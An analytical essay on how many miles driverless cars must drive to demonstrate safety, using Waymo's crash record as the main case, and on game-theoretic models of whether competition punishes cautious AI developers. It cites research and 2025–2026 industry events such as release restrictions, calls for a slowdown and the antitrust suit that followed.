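Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. By the rule of 3, a fleet has to drive about three times that distance without a death, or 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

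The number is huge because deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a long way before a clean record is good evidence of safety. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 99% chance of driving a million miles without a death, and one ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more demanding tests and for less severe outcomes.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
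|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" describes a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles in the paper's first figure on deaths, and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion in its last. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by spring 2026, according to EVwire. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months and 11 billion take 53 years.

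Testing a much safer car would take far fewer than 11 billion miles. Suppose the car causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, and the test allows at most two deaths in 578 million miles. Human drivers would cause about six and pass only 5% of the time, while the safer car would pass 87% of the time. At Waymo's pace, this test would take less than three years.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that the simplest test requires, but that test also requires a record without any deaths. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of deaths that the software caused might leave him out, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison would probably have to include him. With one death,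 the test requires 435 million miles.

The company also cannot keep extending a failed test until the car passes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this raises the chance of passing an unsafe car. Depending on how severe the failure could be, engineers must change the system and start a new test. Waymo updates its software regularly but combines the miles from all versions, so its total reflects average performance across many slightly different systems.

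The number of miles needed also depends on the human benchmark. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven vehicles on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's record up to June 2026 contains about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. The difference in fatal crashes would be statistically significant if none of Waymo's three was fatal, but not if all three were. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

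### What injuries and ordinary crashes show

Waymo's mileage exceeds every figure in the table's last two columns, so the evidence on injuries and crashes is much stronger.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% lower |
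| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes with injury | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower |

The first row comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results. Teoh and colleagues, whose article is a preprint, work outside the company but used its mileage figures. They read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 25 million miles, there were also 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than in the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational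 Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The percentages depend on the benchmark. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and counted only crashes in police records. They also excluded some minor injuries from Waymo's count. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and 76% lower by theirs.

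Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But crashes in which an airbag inflated were 82% less frequent than in the human benchmark, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

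There is no comparable evidence for the faster companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, other companies do not publish their driverless mileage as Waymo does, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes worth reporting in 2023 and 16 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage these counts don't show which was safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, which lets it cover every company. This method can show whether a fleet is unusually prone to one type of crash, relative to others, but not whether it crashes often.

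Even if nobody was hurt in Tesla's 380,000 miles, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about 7.9 per million miles, roughly ten times the reported national rate. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical commentary on Tesla's federal crash filings, Motorhead (2026) argues that the company's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its mileage. Whether eight Cybercab crashes is a good or bad record depends on whether the cars drove several million miles or a few thousand.

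### Simulations, near-misses and minor crashes as a prior

A company must start driverless trips before it can accumulate hundreds of millions of driverless miles. In its first million, Waymo counted two collisions that a human driver would have had to report. Human drivers in the same areas average about four such collisions per million miles, but by chance they would have two or fewer in about a quarter of million-mile samples. Waymo therefore had to base its early decisions to expand mainly on other evidence.

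Supervised driving lets engineers learn about some hazards without anyone being injured. When a trained operator takes over to avoid a crash, engineers can analyse what the car would have done without the intervention. But this depends on the operator paying attention, and Uber's operator was not watching the road.

Simulation can test dangerous situations that are too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these tests are based on mistakes that people make, they would not necessarily reveal one that people rarely make, such as pulling over with someone trapped underneath the car.

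Minor crashes can also help to predict deaths. US roads have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so injury rates can be estimated much sooner than death rates. If driverless injury crashes were as likely to be fatal as human ones, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply about 82% fewer deaths. In Waymo's own data, about 1.6% of its injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% for human drivers, so its crashes appear to be milder. However, the 1.6% figure is based on only about three crashes.

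If all this evidence deserved the weight of 100 million miles without a death, another 175 million would complete the simplest test, by the same addition as in the Beta-prior calculation. But it is hard to decide how much weight the evidence deserves. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, so a record from one city may be a poor guide to another with different traffic. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow, so its miles there provide little evidence about driving in snow.

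### The lives lost by waiting

Caution also leads to deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared a policy that allows driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce total deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

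RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, early release brings nearly perfect cars only about five years sooner. Most of the 520,000 extra lives saved probably come from starting sales 20 years earlier, because people replace their cars slowly. The scenarios also assume the speed of learning, since the model's users must supply the pace of both adoption and improvement (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The model therefore shows what follows if deployment speeds up learning, but it is not evidence that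 deployment does so.

Kalra and Groves consider it implausible that driverless cars could improve rapidly without widespread use. Waymo's history only partly supports that view. Its cars already had fewer crashes than human drivers while the fleet was still small, although they had driven millions of miles on public roads by then.

A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10% rule. By the formula behind the last row of Kalra and Paddock's table, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles, or roughly 245 years at Waymo's recent pace. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra, who co-wrote both studies, as saying that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that level of safety. RAND disclosed that her husband had worked on Google's driverless cars and had co-founded another company in the field,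 and said this did not influence the research.

She also warned that a crash could provoke a backlash and halt the technology for 20 years. Even if a backlash after early release prevented any lives from being saved before 2070, and waiting carried no such risk, early release would save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. If the halt were less complete, the chance would have to be higher. The argument for early release is therefore fairly robust within this scenario, provided the cars are safer than human drivers at the start. If they are more dangerous, releasing them early causes more deaths until they improve.

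Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology. It estimated that its cars had about 13 fewer injury crashes a week in spring 2026 than human drivers would have had. At that scale, a year's pause would mean nearly 700 more injury crashes if people drove the same miles instead. A pause in 2020, when the fleet was tiny, would have had almost no immediate effect on injuries, though it might have postponed everything that followed.

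### What four companies can show

A company can start slowly and still build a large fleet, as Waymo did. Its slow start took years but did not determine how fast it grew later. One incident can set a fast company back longer than caution would have. Cruise lost its California permits within three weeks of its incident and never returned to driverless service.

It is much harder to show that Waymo survived because it was cautious. If a coin flip had decided whether each of the four companies lasted until 2026, the slowest would still have survived half the time. Argo AI, a developer funded by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 after its backers withdrew, though it had not had a crash as notorious as Uber's or Cruise's. Tesla has stayed in business despite fatal crashes involving its driver assistance.

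The incidents also don't fit the labels "slow" and "fast" well. Uber still had an operator in the car but relied too much on that person's attention. In San Francisco, another driver hit the pedestrian first, and Cruise's dealings with regulators made the consequences worse. The Dallas death began in a similar way, but Waymo opened its service to the public in three more cities within a month. Waymo's long record, the details of the crash, or the public's familiarity with driverless cars by 2026 may have protected it.

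Money could also explain Waymo's lead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could support Waymo for more than a decade before it had a substantial business, which a smaller company might not have survived. But wealth alone was not enough, since General Motors was also rich and gave up. Another possible explanation is technology. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo argues that gradually turning driver assistance into full autonomy is a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). If that is right, Waymo's lead could come from its engineering rather than its pace.

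Safety may also determine how fast a company expands, rather than the reverse. A company whose cars rarely crash can expand quickly because regulators and customers have little reason to object. The effect is stronger where regulators can withdraw permits. When California suspended Cruise, Waymo lost its main driverless rival in San Francisco.

Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a driver was present. Researchers could then compare Waymo's first million driverless miles with Tesla's, and check whether crash rates rise when a company enters a new city or expands faster than usual.

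## Whether competition punishes the cautious developer

Four taxi companies are too few to show whether caution loses markets, but the argument that it does can be tested premise by premise:

- Caution delays the product.
- The delay loses the market to a faster rival.
- The lost market is worth more to the firm than the accidents that haste would make it pay for.
- No regulation or customer changes this.

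If all four premises hold, cautious developers have to speed up or go out of business, and only those that explore fast remain.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. If one is fast and the other cautious, the fast one wins the whole market. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning it. A fast firm also pays an expected accident cost c, whether or not it wins. The table shows each firm's expected gain.

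| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 50 | 0 |
| Firm is fast | 100 − c | 50 − c |

If c is 20, a firm with a cautious rival expects 80 from haste and 50 from caution. With a hasty rival, it expects 30 from haste and nothing from caution. Both firms therefore choose haste and expect 30 each, although each would expect 50 if both were cautious. The same happens for any c between 0 and 50. Above 50, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

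Liability law can move c across that line. Suppose haste brings a 10% chance of an accident that does 800 in damage, so the expected damage is 80. A firm that must pay for a quarter of the damage has a c of 20 and hurries. If the law makes it pay for three quarters, c rises to 60 and it slows down. But a firm with assets of 200 can't pay more than 200, so its c is at most 20 whatever a court orders.

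Knowing more about the hazards beforehand shortens the delay that caution causes. Let p be the chance that a fast firm beats a cautious one. Whichever speed its rival chooses, a firm gains from haste only if c is below 100p − 50. The original example assumes p = 100%, but a shorter delay lowers p. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a formula in which each month of lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by about 1.08.

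Suppose the cautious firm can run 25 safety trials a month. With the uniform prior from the earlier calculation, it needs 298 harmless trials, so it finishes about 12 months late, p is 71%, and rushing is worthwhile if c is below 21. With the stronger prior, it needs only 99, so it finishes 4 months late, p is 57%, and rushing is worthwhile only if c is below about 7. But if the stronger prior is unsound, the firm could miss the hazard by testing too little.

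### How well the premises hold

Caution does not always delay a product by much. The cooling controllers kept their buildings running while they learned, and in the bridge game a strict limit barely slowed a learner with an accurate prior. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect caution to take more time and money when the resources spent on testing could have sped up development. They add that caution can reduce performance, as when a company limits the speed of its driverless cars, or mean giving up a profitable product.

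Sometimes a safer design also performs better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in text before they answer, which improves their results and makes them easier to oversee. It recommends measuring the trade-off on realistic tasks, since a safer design may reduce performance less than its developers assume.

Whether a company loses the market by delaying depends on the industry. A company that arrives first may secure patents, scarce chips and skilled staff, and its customers may find it expensive to switch. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and knows more about what customers want and regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that the advantages of arriving late often outweigh those of arriving first. They also point out that AI development may have no end point. If so, a company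 that falls behind can catch up, but the leaders also have a continuing reason to hurry.

Accidents can cost a firm a lot, as they did Cruise, but many of the people a product harms are not its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. A company has less reason to prevent harm to outsiders like these unless the law makes it pay.

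Customers can reward safety only if they can recognize it, and few can judge a complex AI system before buying it. Regulators may lack the same information, and AI companies can move to another country to avoid regulation. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not cut safety to get there first. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. If so, competition punishes caution mainly in industries where companies still pay for little of the harm they cause, and governments can make them pay for more of it.

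### What rivals know about each other

The two firms in the example could only be fast or cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build a powerful AI in which each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

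Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.

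The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They produce the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
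| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts safety when its nearest rival is close behind. This information about rivals differs from a better prior about hazards, which would make a given level of safety easier to reach.

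In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version about states competing for a military technology. A parameter m sets how much a lead matters. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10. They found that the race is safer when states' capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead almost decides the race. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close.

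Neither model lets competitors respond to each other's actions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to keep pace with it, their profits grow by 2% a year. Together, they do better by slowing down if racing would bring a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year. But each could still gain by pulling ahead of the other, so they may not both stay slow. Fudenberg and Koh proved that when the risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither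 firm gains by changing its own. When the risk is high, the strategy of mutual restraint they study is an equilibrium and racing is not. At risks in between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden for longer, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem when firms cannot monitor each other well. At high risk, each would stop if its rival stopped, but with poor monitoring they end up in a war of attrition. Seeing a rival's progress therefore helps when firms can react to it, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns it is in a close race can respond only by cutting its own safety.

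In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to who was ahead. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This supports the idea that competition itself encourages risk-taking, although a laboratory game has no regulators, customers or real accidents.

### When firms spend safety gains on speed

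In the two-firm example, a better prior could only help the cautious firm, because neither firm could go faster than "fast". Real developers may take more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes every product safer at a given level of performance, but companies then push performance further to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. Companies already close to their maximum performance do not cancel the benefit, because they have little room to increase it.

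Gan estimates the size of this effect for three AI companies. His model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

| How the companies choose | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
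|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each for itself, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Delay helps because companies learn about safety in the meantime. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Without such learning, companies would have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

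If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%. Better knowledge still makes the race safer, but competition cancels about a quarter of the gain.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% in his model from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose the 50% share he had assumed. His results show how much a race of that speed could matter if those assumptions were right, but they cannot show that real companies are racing.

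### Learning about harm by waiting or by using the product

How cautious a society should be depends on how it learns about the harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people learn about a new technology's dangers simply as time passes. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, and if it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. If there has been no disaster after 20 years, the chance that there will ever be one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

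When disaster strikes, half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back, so it is best to start with the least dangerous uses and add others as confidence grows. This takes about 40 years in one version of the example. It takes almost 60 in a version where the technology improves faster, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Left to themselves, firms adopt too early, since they bear only part of the damage. They can also adopt in the wrong order if the owners of the uses that harm society most bear little of that harm.

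The website in the bandit example would have learned nothing about its untried pages by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, similarly assumes that harms come to light only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3. The first period then loses 0.05 on average, which is enough to reject the technology if nobody can learn anything.

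But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful technology, it has a 65% chance of having a harmless one to keep in the second period. Counting second-period benefits at 90% of their value, the expected total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.54, so immediate adoption is worthwhile. Under the same assumptions, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 49%, compared with 33% without learning.

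If society can't withdraw the technology, the best choice in this example is to start at about half of full adoption. Someone who was initially confident that the technology was safe would also start more slowly than they would without the chance to learn. Gans concludes that laboratory testing favours waiting, whereas learning through use generally favours faster adoption.

His model is about what would be best for society. But a private developer may release a product quickly because other people bear the damage, even if it also learns a great deal from the release. The driverless-taxi companies could learn from using their cars and withdraw them, but withdrawing them did not undo the injuries.

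### What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

Some developers make part of their caution conditional on their rivals' behaviour. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Such a clause limits what a careful company can lose to a careless one, but it also allows one careless company to lower the standard at others. The clause shows that OpenAI considered competitive pressure serious enough to plan for.

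Developers have also held products back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a newer Anthropic model first, ahead of OpenAI's best. Anthropic evidently kept its technical position despite the restriction, although the ranking doesn't measure lost sales.

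This slower release is not evidence that Anthropic explored more slowly in training. A company can keep a model from the public while using it to build the next one. It may also have more computing power for research, because it has fewer customers to serve. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a capable model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Holding back a release reduces some of the danger from use but none of the danger from training. It can also make rivals' progress harder to see, and Fudenberg and Koh found restraint harder to sustain when progress is harder to observe.

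In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to control the pace. If these leaders expected to profit from outpacing everyone else, they would have little commercial reason to want a common limit. Their support fits the two-firm example, where both firms prefer mutual caution but neither wants to be cautious alone. Critics offered another explanation for the support, that government intervention could protect established companies from competition.

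Competition law can make such cooperation risky. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The lawsuit does not show that an agreement existed. But the threat of litigation makes coordinating a slowdown riskier, and a company that simply goes faster does not face this kind of claim.

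Eleven days later, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

More safety work could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the companies raise their research share to 75%. The model leaves out lawsuits and customers who avoid unsafe products. If courts and customers used the audits' findings, a careless company would pay for more of the harm it caused, and c would rise.
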